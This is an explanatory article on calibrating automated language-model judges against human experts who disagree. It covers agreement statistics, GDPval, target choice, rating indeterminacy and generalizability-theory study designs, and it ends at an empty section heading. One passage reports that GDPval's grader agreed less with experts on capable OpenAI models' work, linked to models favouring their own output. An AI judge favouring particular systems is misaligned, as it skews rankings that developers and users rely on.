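# Calibrating automated judges when the human experts themselves disagree

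## Why agreement with experts is hard to interpret

An automated judge is a language model that scores or labels an AI system's output in place of a human expert, using a fixed prompt and fixed settings. Each piece of output, such as an answer, an essay or a transcript, is called a response. Developers use automated judges mainly because expert time is scarce. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work built at OpenAI, reports that professionals took over an hour on average to grade a single comparison.

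Before relying on a judge, developers usually check it on a calibration set, which is a set of responses that both the experts and the judge have scored. They use it to adjust the judge and to measure how well it matches the experts, often with a single agreement figure. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, found 13 studies with such a figure, ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83. These figures are hard to interpret because they compare the judge with people who often disagree with one another, rather than with an answer key.

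"Calibration" also has another meaning in machine learning. A model's stated probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true. One of the GDPval prompts requires the model doing the work to end with such a probability, a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the submission is correct. Calibrating a judge to experts instead means bringing its scores into line with theirs. A judge could state its confidence accurately and still mark every essay a point lower than the experts do.

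### What the agreement statistics measure

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two raters give the same label. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, used a language model to mark answers correct or incorrect and compared its labels with human ones. The human raters were two of the study's authors, who worked from official answers and did not need legal training. The model and the humans both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, so percent agreement was 88.3%.

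Raters who labelled at random would agree some of the time too, and they would agree often if one label were much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. In the legal study the judge accepted 62.1% of answers and the humans 72.0%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or 55.3%. Kappa is then 0.74.

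The gap between raw agreement and kappa, which *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls "kappa deflation", can be large. If experts pass 90 of 100 responses, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero. The healthcare review includes a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Kappa can also mislead when labels are lopsided. If two raters each fail one response out of 50, but not the same one, they agree on 96% of the set and their kappa is slightly below zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason, since its validation sets are lopsided by design; on one set, the annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 items.

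In the legal study, the judge was stricter than the humans in almost all of their disagreements. It rejected answers that humans accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted answers that humans rejected in only 0.9%. This is a difference in severity, a rater's tendency to score lower or higher than other raters across all responses. Severity lowers percent agreement and usually kappa, but it can't be detected from either number. If the same disagreements were split evenly between the two directions, percent agreement would still be 88.3% and kappa would still round to 0.74.

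Scores on an ordered scale need other statistics, because a small disagreement should count less than a large one. Suppose an expert scores five responses 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A strict judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, always one point lower. An erratic judge scores them 3, 2, 4, 6 and 5, which matches the expert's average but reverses the order of two neighbouring pairs.

Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the two raters' scores to the average expected if their scores were paired at random. For the strict judge these averages are 1 and 5, so kappa is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80.

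Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The strict judge always scores one point below the expert, so their scores lie exactly on a line and the correlation is 1.00. It would still be 1.00 if the judge took off three points.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It has two common versions. The "absolute agreement" version counts differences in severity as error. With the strict judge, the responses contribute a variance of 2.5 and the gap in severity contributes 0.5, so the correlation is 2.5/3.0, or 0.83. The "consistency" version excludes differences in severity and gives 1.00.

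| Statistic | Strict judge | Erratic judge | Registers a difference in severity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 20% | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 | No |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.80 | No |

Neither quadratic weighted kappa nor the absolute version of the intraclass correlation distinguishes these two judges. (The two statistics are usually close; Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes quadratic weighted kappa as an estimate of the intraclass correlation.) A developer can fully correct the strict judge by adding a point to every score, but no such adjustment would help the erratic one. A difference in severity lowers both statistics, but neither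 shows that severity is the cause. Identifying a judge's problem therefore takes at least two figures, such as a correlation and the average difference in scores.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports several statistics because a high correlation can hide disagreement. Its appendix notes that a judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can still correlate highly with human graders, even when its grades are far from theirs. It also reports kappa for the pass mark, since two sets of grades can correlate well but disagree about which answers pass.

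Correlations also depend on how much the responses differ. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated model outputs on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rank correlation between pairs of experts was only 0.158. The average scores were close to the top of the scale, and when almost everything gets a 4 or a 5, the correlation can be low even if raters give similar scores. Most of the judge's scores fell within one point of the experts' mean.

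### A rating as a universe score plus error

All of these statistics compare one rating with another, and either rating may be off. A simple model from educational measurement makes this explicit:

rating = universe score + error

The universe score is the average score a response would get across all the experts and conditions one would accept as equivalent. Classical test theory, the older branch of the field, calls it the true score. If a response has a universe score of 4 and three experts give it 5, 3 and 4, their errors are +1, −1 and 0. Nobody observes the universe score directly, because most of the ratings it averages were never made.

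"Error" here can have several sources. An expert may be severe in general, may hold a considered view of this particular response that other experts don't share, or may have read it when tired. Classical test theory combines all of these into one error term. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that generalizability theory splits the error by source into variance components.

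Even the undivided version changes how to interpret an agreement figure. When a judge and an expert differ, the judge may be closer to the universe score. The expert's error also lowers agreement, as the judge's does, so the same judge will look better or worse depending on whose ratings it is compared with. In one study in the healthcare review, a judge agreed with the majority of the experts 51% of the time and with at least one of them 83% of the time, but the second test is easy to pass when experts are divided.

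In the managerial study, the judge correlated with the mean of the 16 experts far better than the experts correlated with each other. The study concludes that the judge follows aggregate opinion more consistently than one expert follows another. That may well be true, but a mean of 16 ratings contains much less random error than a single rating, so the judge had a less noisy target than any expert had. A fair comparison would also correlate each expert with the mean of the other 15.

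### GDPval: 66% beside 71%

GDPval illustrates the difficulty with real data because its human graders are working professionals and it reports both kinds of agreement. The tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by human professionals and some by AI models. OpenAI also built an automated grader on its model GPT-5. The grader received the request, the reference files, two pieces of work and a rubric, and had to pick the better piece (Patwardhan et al., ICLR 2026 version).

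A verdict scores 1 if it favors the model's work, 0 if it favors the human's, and 0.5 if it is a tie. Agreement on a comparison is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts' scores, so a tie and a clear preference count as half agreement. Average agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the automated grader and an expert.

Whether 65.7% is good depends a great deal on what one puts next to it. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found that dietitians agreed with a language model's overall preferences 68% of the time and clinical psychologists 64%, and they took this as a reason to keep human experts in the process. Patwardhan and colleagues had nearly the same number, set it beside the experts' agreement with one another, and described the grader as only 5% below it. (They too decline to treat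 it as a full substitute for experts.)

The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Under GDPval's scoring, a coin toss earns 50% whatever the experts prefer, so both rates should be measured from 50%. The grader gained 15.7 points over chance, about three quarters of the 20.8 points a second expert gained. Dividing 65.7 by 70.8 makes the grader look 93% as good as an expert because it includes the agreement a coin toss would earn.

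Even 50% is a low baseline here, because the experts' verdicts were lopsided. The paper reports how often experts preferred the work of four OpenAI models to the human's: 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Leaving ties aside, a rule of always choosing the human's work would agree with the experts on 87.5%, 70.9%, 64.8% and 61.0% of these comparisons, or 71% on average. This rule requires no judgment of quality, yet it does about as well as the grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. The comparison is rough, because ties would shift these figures and the grader's figure also covers stronger competitors such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the time. Following the rule may also be feasible, since the paper concedes that stylistic habits may have given away which work came from a model.

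Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa because their verdicts are ordered scores. This seems a weak reason, since weighted kappa handles ordered scores, as does the ordinal form of Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that allows any number of raters and missing ratings. Correcting for chance, as both statistics do, would matter more now because the mix of verdicts has changed. The ICLR poster for *GDPval* reports that the best updated model wins or ties roughly 74% of the time against professionals. An agreement figure from the 2025 models would not apply to that model, even if the grader stayed the same.

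The experts' 70.8% agreement with each other is no easier to interpret, because it fits two explanations. The experts may share a standard but apply it inconsistently, in which case each would reverse a fair number of verdicts on a second look. Or they may stand by their verdicts because some care most about accuracy and others about presentation. Then there is no single standard to match, and a judge at 66% might be siding with one group throughout. A judge with less random error than a typical expert could also exceed 70.8%, agreeing with experts more often than they agree with each other, up to a limit set by the noise in the experts' ratings.

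The effect of a judge's errors also depends on whether they favour particular AI systems. The GDPval grader agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, which GDPval links to evidence that models often favour their own output. Two judges could both agree with experts 66% of the time, with one making mistakes at random and the other mostly in favour of one company's models. Over hundreds of comparisons, random mistakes shrink the measured differences between systems but tend to leave their order intact, whereas a consistent preference can put the wrong system first, and collecting more comparisons will not correct it.

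### A running example

Suppose four experts each rate the same 100 responses once, on a numerical scale, and a developer wants to use their ratings to validate a judge. About half of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the responses. A small part comes from severity, because some experts mark a little lower than others across the board. The remainder is large, and neither the general quality of the response nor the severity of the expert explains it. Some of it is stable disagreement, which would persist if the expert rated the response again. Some is inconsistency, which means that the same expert rates the same response differently on different occasions. Because each expert rated each response only once, the developer cannot tell how much of the remainder is stable disagreement and how much is inconsistency.

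## Deciding what the judge should match

The developer in the running example has four expert ratings for every response and wants to know how well a judge matches them. When the experts disagree, the answer depends on the target the judge is compared with. The target could be the experts' average, the verdict of any one expert, the whole spread of their opinions, or a standard that doesn't come from the panel. The developer should choose a target before validating the judge, based on how they will use it, because a judge usually scores better against some targets than others and it is tempting to report the most favorable one.

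### Four possible targets

If the judge's scores will be averaged across responses, the panel's average is the natural target. A developer who compares two AI systems over 500 responses wants each system's mean score, and would have averaged the experts' ratings anyway. The ideal judge would give each response its universe score. Any departure from that score counts as error, even if it reflects an expert's considered view. For labels such as pass and fail, developers usually take the majority vote instead of an average.

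A judge that will replace a single expert should be compared with a randomly chosen expert. Many essays have only one marker and many reported comments have only one moderator, so the people affected already depend on which expert they happen to get. The comparison should measure how often the judge would make the same decision as that expert. Under this target, no expert's rating counts as an error, and the judge loses credit on each response in proportion to the share of experts who would have decided differently.

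When the split among experts matters, the judge should match the full distribution of their opinions. A hospital might want a clinician to review any answer that a quarter of clinicians would call unsafe, even if most would approve it. The judge has to estimate the share of experts who would give each label, and its error is the gap between the estimated and actual shares. A judge that always picks the majority label can still estimate these shares badly.

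The last target is a single authoritative standard, either a fact, such as a biopsy result, or a ruling by a body with the right to decide, such as an examination board. Any rating that departs from the standard is an error, even if the whole panel agrees on it. Experts' ratings are useful here only as evidence of what the standard requires.

Suppose 60% of experts would pass a response. Whether a judge is right to pass it depends on what the judge is meant to match. The judge is right if the target is the majority vote of a large panel. If the target is a randomly chosen expert, it is right 60% of the time, the best any judge could do on this response. If the target is the distribution of expert verdicts, the correct output is a 60% chance of a pass, and a flat "pass" overstates the support by 40 percentage points. If an authoritative standard exists, the judge is either right or wrong,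 and the experts' vote is rather weak evidence of which.

### Two questions for choosing a method

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, offer a decision tree for choosing how to score a classifier. A classifier is any system that assigns labels, so the same reasoning covers automated judges. The first question in the tree is whether each item has an objectively correct answer, a property they call objectivity. The next is whether a mistake does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one, which they call equanimity.

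The second answer can depend on whose losses the developer counts. A missed tumour harms the patient just as much whether or not most radiologists would have spotted it. But the hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than for missing one that 60% would have caught.

| Is there an objective answer? | Is every error equally harmful? | Are the correct answers available? | How to score the judge |
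|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | – | Against each expert separately, then average the scores |
| Yes | No | Either | Against each expert separately, then average the scores |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Against the correct answers |
| Yes | Yes | No | No method has a theoretical justification |

Resnick and colleagues call scoring a judge against individual experts, even when an objective answer exists, a pragmatic choice for cases where obvious mistakes are worse. If 90% of experts would pass a response, a judge scores 0.9 on average for passing it and 0.1 for failing it, a difference of 0.8. If only 60% would pass it, the difference is 0.2. The clear case therefore carries four times as much weight. Other formulas could also penalise obvious mistakes more heavily, but this one needs only the experts' ratings, and nobody has to choose a weight.

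### Why average the scores and not the ratings

When several experts have labelled each response, evaluators commonly compare the judge with the experts' majority vote, which should cancel out individual quirks. Resnick and colleagues prove that this comparison gives a biased result if the real target is a randomly chosen expert.

Their counterexample is the 60–40 split again. Suppose that 60% of experts would pass each response in a set, and that the judge passes every response. A randomly chosen expert agrees with the judge 60% of the time, but the majority of three experts agrees with it about 65% of the time, the majority of 11 about 75%, and the majority of 101 about 98%. Agreement rises even though the judge hasn't changed, because the more popular label is more likely to win the vote in a larger panel. The majority label also doesn't show whether any experts disagreed.

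The remedy is to calculate the judge's agreement with each expert separately and average the results. In the running example, this means averaging four figures. The mean is an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would agree with an expert drawn from the same population, and it varies less from sample to sample than a figure based on one expert. The GDPval figure of 65.7% is similar, since it averages the grader's agreement with individual verdicts.

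Majority voting can also rank two judges in the wrong order. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are clear, with 95% of experts choosing a pass on each, and the other 60 are contested, with 55% choosing a fail. A judge that passes everything agrees with a random expert on an average of 40 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.45 = 65 responses, while one that fails everything agrees on only 35. Yet when scored against the majority vote of a very large panel, the judge that passes everything gets 40 right and the one that fails everything gets 60. The order reverses because a judge gets as much credit for matching a 55% majority as a 95% one, so the 60 contested responses outweigh the 40 clear ones.

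Numerical scores are less sensitive to this choice, provided that the developer measures error by squared differences. For any single response,

average squared difference from the experts = squared difference from their mean + variance of their ratings

where the variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. Suppose four experts score a response 2, 3, 3 and 4, so that the mean is 3 and the variance is 0.5. A judge that gives it a 3 has an average squared difference of 0.5 from the experts, and a judge that gives it a 4 has 1.5. Measured against the mean, the errors are 0 and 1. The variance is the same for every judge, so both methods rank judges in the same order, although the error against individual experts is always at least as large. Percent agreement has no such property.

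Resnick and colleagues treat every label as a valid judgment when no objective answer exists. That has a cost. If an expert clicks the wrong button, the slip becomes an opinion that the judge should have matched. The method also takes the experts as they come. If they differ systematically from the people whose judgment matters, the average will be biased however many of them there are. (The paper also defines rater equivalence, the size of the human panel that would score as well as the classifier, which is more useful for deciding whether a judge can replace an expert.)

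### The case without a justified method

The difficult case is when a task has a correct answer that nobody knows and every mistake does equal harm. Resnick and colleagues show that no finite panel size always gives the same score as the correct answers would. A bigger panel isn't even reliably better, because scoring against a single rater can rank two classifiers correctly when scoring against the majority vote of three raters reverses the order.

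Agreement with experts can be misleading because a judge may share their mistakes. Suppose the experts' labels are right on 90% of responses. A perfect judge would agree with them 90% of the time, differing only where they were wrong. A judge that repeated all of the experts' mistakes and made its own on another 10% of responses would also agree with the labels 90% of the time, but it would be right on only 80% of responses. To tell these judges apart, a developer would have to know how each judge's errors overlap with the experts'. Statistical corrections often assume that the judge's errors are independent of the experts'. Resnick and colleagues consider this assumption unsafe because automated systems may rely on different features from people, or process them differently.

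They expect this case to be uncommon. They argue that when the truth is unobservable, the concept is usually subjective, and that when it is objective, obvious errors rarely do the same harm as borderline ones. This seems too optimistic for evaluations of expert work. A benchmark may contain hundreds of medical answers that no patient ever acted on, so there are no outcomes to check them against. Whether a recommended dose is dangerous is still a matter of fact, and a dangerous dose harms the patient whether or not most doctors would have noticed the danger. The practical solution is to establish the correct answer for at least part of the calibration set, for instance through an investigation that would be too slow for the whole set. If even that is impossible, a developer can still report agreement with the experts, but shouldn't present it as accuracy.

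### When an expert would accept more than one rating

So far each expert has had one answer in mind. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where an expert might find several answers reasonable. A rater asked whether a reply is helpful could defend "yes" because it is thorough and "no" because it is far too long. Most rating forms use forced choice, where the rater must pick one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every option the rater considers reasonable.

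The same 60–40 split can come from very different opinions. In one panel, 60% of the experts accept only a pass and 40% accept only a fail. In another, 20% accept only a pass, and 80% accept either verdict and toss a coin when they have to choose one. If every expert must choose, both panels give 60% passes. But if a judge passes the response, 40% of the first panel will think the verdict is wrong, while nobody in the second panel will.

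An earlier draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out a model of how such opinions turn into recorded ratings. It begins with the response sets that raters would endorse consistently if they worked carefully. Some raters then overlook an option or include one by mistake, so the set they would report differs from the one they hold. Finally, forced choice makes each rater reduce the set to a single option. In symbols,

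O = F(Eθ)

Here θ lists the share of raters who hold each response set, and O lists the share who pick each option on the form. E contains the probabilities of reporting each set given the set a rater really holds, and F contains the probabilities of picking each option given the reported set. θ captures real differences in interpretation between raters, while E covers lapses of attention. The model makes the strong assumption that all raters share the same E and F for a given response, although some experts are surely more careful than others.

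Even if nobody makes a mistake, O does not determine θ unless the form has an option for every possible response set. The two panels above, for example, have the same O but different θ. For a pass-or-fail question, the developer can fix this by adding "either is reasonable" as a third option and telling the experts to choose it whenever they would accept both verdicts.

Forced choice does the most damage when the experts and the judge settle their doubts differently. Suppose the 80% of the second panel who would accept either verdict play safe and pick a fail three times out of four. The other 20% accept only a pass, so 40% of the panel passes the response. Suppose also that a judge, run many times on the response, has the same response sets in the same proportions but picks a pass three times out of four when it would accept either verdict. It passes the response 80% of the time. The majority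 votes disagree, although the judge and the experts would accept the same verdicts.

In the draft's simulations, this effect mattered more than rater error for choosing the best judge. Errors in the human ratings affect the comparison for all the candidate judges, so they change the ranking relatively little, whereas the habits behind F differ from judge to judge. The draft recommends that developers who have only forced choices compare the judge's distribution of answers with the experts' distribution, not just the most common answers.

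Guerdan and colleagues tested the usual validation method, choosing the judge that agrees most with forced-choice ratings, on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models. The judge chosen this way sometimes performed worse than the one chosen with response sets, by 31% in the worst case.

The draft gives more detail on a smaller experiment with five models and one dataset, Civil Comments, whose comments carry human toxicity ratings. The experiment measured each judge's consistency, meaning how often it would make the same decision as the human raters about which comments to suppress. Selecting the judge by agreement with the majority vote always led to Claude Sonnet 3.5. Because the human ratings were forced choices, the response sets behind them had to be assumed, and the experiment used a sensitivity parameter that ranged from 0 to 0.4. For values up to 0.2, Sonnet was the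 best judge, with a consistency between 0.61 and 0.68. At 0.3, Sonnet fell to 0.55 while Mistral Small reached 0.84. At 0.4, Sonnet was at 0.42 and Mistral Small at 1.00.

So the usual method chose a much worse judge only under some assumptions about what the raters would have accepted. Mistral Small's consistency rose from 0.06 to 1.00 across the parameter's range, which suggests that changing the parameter reversed the human decision on most of the comments. That makes the size of the loss hard to trust. The mechanism still seems sound, and a developer can check whether it matters for their own data by asking the experts for response sets on part of the calibration set. If the experts almost never accept more than one option, forced choice loses little.

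### A bar examination with a gap in its rules

The grading rules for the Thai bar examination could be read in two ways. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three examiners and 26 language models score the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10, with three answers from each of five candidates. Every grader worked from the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's essay.

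Over all 15 answers, the examiners' Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.75 on two of the questions but −0.34 on the other, which was about whether a company is bound by agreements its director makes with outsiders.

Three candidates reached the right conclusion on that question without citing Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the exception that decides the case. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, with two grades in between. The regulation has no rule for an answer that omits the decisive section. Examiner A gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2 points, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8. The usual pass mark for a session of three questions is 15 out of 30, so a gap of six or seven points on one essay could decide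 whether a candidate passes.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since examiner A was severe on all three essays with the same omission and often close to the others elsewhere. The graders disagreed about how many points to deduct for the omission, but they don't seem to have disagreed about the content of the essays. The study examined three of the language models more closely, and every one of their justifications mentioned the missing section, yet they still gave between 5.5 and 7 points.

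None of the 26 models reproduced examiner A's reading. On the three essays, 22 of them averaged at least 5 points, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as matching B and C's reading, and three fell between the two readings. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with scores of 1, 5.5 and 0.5, but its correlation with A over all 15 answers was only 0.22. Selecting a judge by its agreement with the panel would have made A's reading even less likely to be represented, because a judge that shared it would have disagreed with two of the three examiners and scored poorly.

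Three essays on one question, with one dissenting examiner, are too few to show that language models generally miss minority opinions, but they do show how much the choice of target matters. One of the essays received 1 point from A, 7 from B and 8 from C, an average of 5.3. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave it 5.5, which is close to the panel's average and looks more like a compromise than agreement with the majority.

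Another judge might give the essay 7.5 instead of that 5.5. The average squared difference from the three examiners' scores is 9.6 for 5.5 and 14.3 for 7.5, so the compromise of 5.5 is better by that measure. But 7.5 is within a point of two examiners' scores, while 5.5 is not within a point of any. If the aim is to reproduce the distribution, neither score is enough, and the judge should report that about a third of examiners would call the reasoning unusable (a very rough estimate, with only three examiners). An examination board would probably want a ruling on how many points to deduct for a missing citation, rather than any of these.

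### Would a better rubric remove the disagreement?

A natural objection is that the experts should never have disagreed like this, because someone should have written a clearer rubric or had the examiners discuss a few sample essays before marking. On this view, a developer who designs a validation around such splits is working around a problem that could have been fixed in a morning.

For the Thai examination, the objection is largely right. The disagreement came mostly from three essays with missing citations, and without them the examiners' alpha rises from 0.36 to 0.73. One sentence in the regulation about such omissions might well have prevented it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that training and adjudication raise agreement between markers in writing assessment. They held no practice round because it would have erased the variation they wanted to study, and because Thai examiners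 don't have one before each session either.

That last point limits the objection, however. If working examiners mark without a practice round, agreement within a specially trained panel will overstate how well a judge matches the marking that candidates receive. A developer who wants the judge to apply an official standard should first train the experts in that standard, but should skip this training if the judge is meant to stand in for an ordinary examiner.

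Clarifying the rubric also means choosing between the experts. The sentence about missing citations would make either A's marks or those of B and C wrong. The Bar Council has the authority to decide which, but the developer of a judge usually doesn't. If the developer writes the rule anyway, the experts will agree more because they are following the developer's instructions. High agreement between the judge and the experts will then show that the judge follows those instructions too, not that the experts think the rule is right. On some questions, such as whether a remark is offensive, people with different backgrounds may still disagree however clear the rubric is, and a rule would only record whose view prevailed.

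Discussion among the experts raises a similar problem. It can uncover a misread passage or an overlooked fact, but it can also lead a junior expert to give way to a senior one. Ratings made after the discussion are no longer independent, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a new expert would have thought. It is safer to collect independent ratings first, discuss the largest disagreements afterwards, and keep both sets of ratings. If the discussion reveals a gap in the rubric, the developer can ask whoever owns the standard to fill it, then have experts who took no part in the discussion rate some new responses under the revised rule.

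## Choosing which sources of disagreement to measure

Once the developer has chosen a target, their plan for collecting ratings determines which sources of disagreement they can measure. In generalizability theory, a facet is any source of variation in the measurement. Common facets are the experts, the occasions on which they rate, the criteria in the rubric, the tasks, and the AI systems that produced the responses. A study can measure the effect of a facet only if that facet varies within the study. For example, if a single expert rates every response, the developer can't tell whether that expert is severe or lenient, even by adding more responses.

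*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same problem with the wording of a judge's prompt. In a pilot, a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. This could pass for perfect reliability, but repeating a judge with the same prompt measures only the randomness in its output. To find out how much the wording matters, a developer has to paraphrase the scoring instruction while keeping the responses and the checklist the same. (Three paraphrases, the paper warns, are too few for a precise estimate.)

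### What each facet can hide

If only one expert rates the responses, the developer can't separate that person's severity, opinions and mistakes from the properties of the responses. Using several experts helps, but only if the developer records who gave each rating. Otherwise, consistent differences between raters can look like random scatter. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Rater A gave higher scores than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower scores in 15%. Rater C also gave the highest ratings for potential harm, which suggests a consistently critical view of the responses rather than carelessness.

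A single overall score can hide differences between rubric criteria. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human reviews of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. One reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations below another on latency, which requires judging how long a pause is too long, but only 0.13 below on conversation structure. The same reviewer was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often in the same batches. Adding one constant to this reviewer's scores would have left most criteria wrong.

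The choice of tasks matters because experts may agree on some and not on others. The Thai bar study would have missed the gap in the regulation without its question on company law. The choice of systems also matters because a judge may treat responses from different systems differently. The GDPval grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, which a calibration set of responses from one system could not have shown.

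Occasions are the easiest facet to forget. The running example has only one, which is why the developer can't divide its remainder.

Few developers have the resources to vary everything. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests judging a facet by whether it would change the conclusion. A facet that lowers reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 is clearly worth measuring, but one that does not change the ranking of systems may not be, even if its effect is statistically significant. For most calibration sets, this probably means varying experts and tasks throughout, varying systems if the judge will compare them, and repeating ratings on a small subset.

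### Who rates what

Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other, as when four experts all rate the same 100 responses. One facet is nested in another if each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of the other, as when each expert rates a separate batch of 25 responses. Many real layouts are between the two.

| Layout | Who rates what | What the developer can separate | What stays merged |
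|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | A, B, C and D each rate all 100 responses | Responses, severity, remainder | Stable disagreement with inconsistency |
| Crossed and repeated | The same four rate all 100 on two occasions | Responses, severity, stable disagreement, inconsistency | None of these four |
| Overlapping pairs | Two of the four rate each response, in every combination | Responses, severity, remainder | Stable disagreement with inconsistency |
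| Two unidentified raters | Each response has two scores with no names | Responses, all other variation | Severity with the remainder |
| Separate batches | A rates 1–25, B 26–50, C 51–75, D 76–100 | Batches, variation within a batch | Severity with batch quality; responses with the remainder |

In a crossed layout, where every rater scores every item, comparisons between items can be unaffected by even very large differences in rater severity. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative work by teams, four raters scored every submission, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such differences as disagreement, was close to zero. But each team's average included all four raters, so differences in severity affected every team equally and did not change the comparisons. If each rater had scored different teams, a gap of more than two points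 between raters could have been mistaken for a difference in creativity.

Public essay-scoring datasets often have two scores per response from unidentified raters. For such data, *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses a one-way intraclass correlation, which divides the variance into differences between responses and everything else. Suppose the variance components in the running example are 1.00 for responses, 0.20 for severity and 0.80 for the remainder. The one-way correlation is then 1.00/2.00, or 0.50. If the developer knew which expert gave each score, they could also calculate the reliability of one expert's scores for ranking responses. That calculation leaves out severity and gives 1.00/1.80, or 0.56.

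The difference between 0.50 and 0.56 is small here, but the developer can't know that without the experts' names. A one-way correlation of 0.50 would also result from a severity component of 0.90 and a remainder of 0.10. In that case the experts would rank the responses almost identically, and adding a different constant to each expert's scores would remove most of the disagreement.

Assigning overlapping pairs of experts from a group of four requires half as many ratings as having all four rate every item. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), two of four raters scored each consultation, and the agreement figure combined the results for all six possible pairs. When the same rater scored both the AI's and the human's consultation for a case, the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 comparisons. Differences in severity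 between raters can't explain that result, since each comparison involves only one rater.

The overlaps have to link all the experts, directly or through other experts. If experts A and B rate one set of responses while C and D rate another, the developer can compare A with B and C with D. But if A and B give lower scores overall, they may be stricter or may have received worse responses. Having both B and C rate a few of the same responses would let the developer tell which.

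Zhang and Esposito's interview reviews show how a change of raters can hide a trend in scores. The reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. Reviewer A took part in every batch, and reviewer B joined in May and then scored about half of each one. They mostly scored different recordings from the same batch, so comparing them assumes that neither tended to get harder interviews. B scored 0.79 standard deviations below A. Between March and August, the raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjustment for the reviewers it rose by 0.102. The agent was apparently improving, but its raw average stayed flat because a stricter reviewer was doing more of the scoring.

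One varying facet can also be nested within another. *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum* used ratings from four occasions, with tutors nested within occasions. It could estimate how much students' scores changed between occasions, but not how much particular tutors disagreed about particular students.

### Random and fixed facets

A facet is random if the developer would accept other conditions in place of those in the study, and fixed if the study already covers every condition of interest. The four experts are a random facet if they represent the profession, but a fixed one if they are the permanent members of an examination board and nobody else will mark the papers. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* treats raters and writing tasks as random so that its conclusions can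 extend to other raters and tasks like them, and treats the type of task as fixed because every form of the test contains the same two types.

Treating the experts as random or fixed affects reliability, according to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*. Suppose the developer in the running example wants to rank responses by the average of the four experts. If the experts are random, the remainder adds 0.80/4, or 0.20, of error variance to that average, and the reliability is 1.00/1.20, or 0.83. If the experts are fixed and the whole remainder is stable disagreement, the reliability is 1.00, because the same board would give the same average again. If the whole remainder is inconsistency, the reliability is 0.83 either way. The choice therefore matters only to the extent that the disagreement is stable, which is another reason to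 collect some repeated ratings.

The experts are a random facet if the conclusion should still hold after one of them leaves, even if the developer recruited them from a list of acquaintances. Calling the facet fixed makes the reliability look better, but that isn't a good reason to do it. Treating the experts as random doesn't make them representative, though, and two or three people give only a very rough idea of how much a profession varies.

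### Single responses or whole systems

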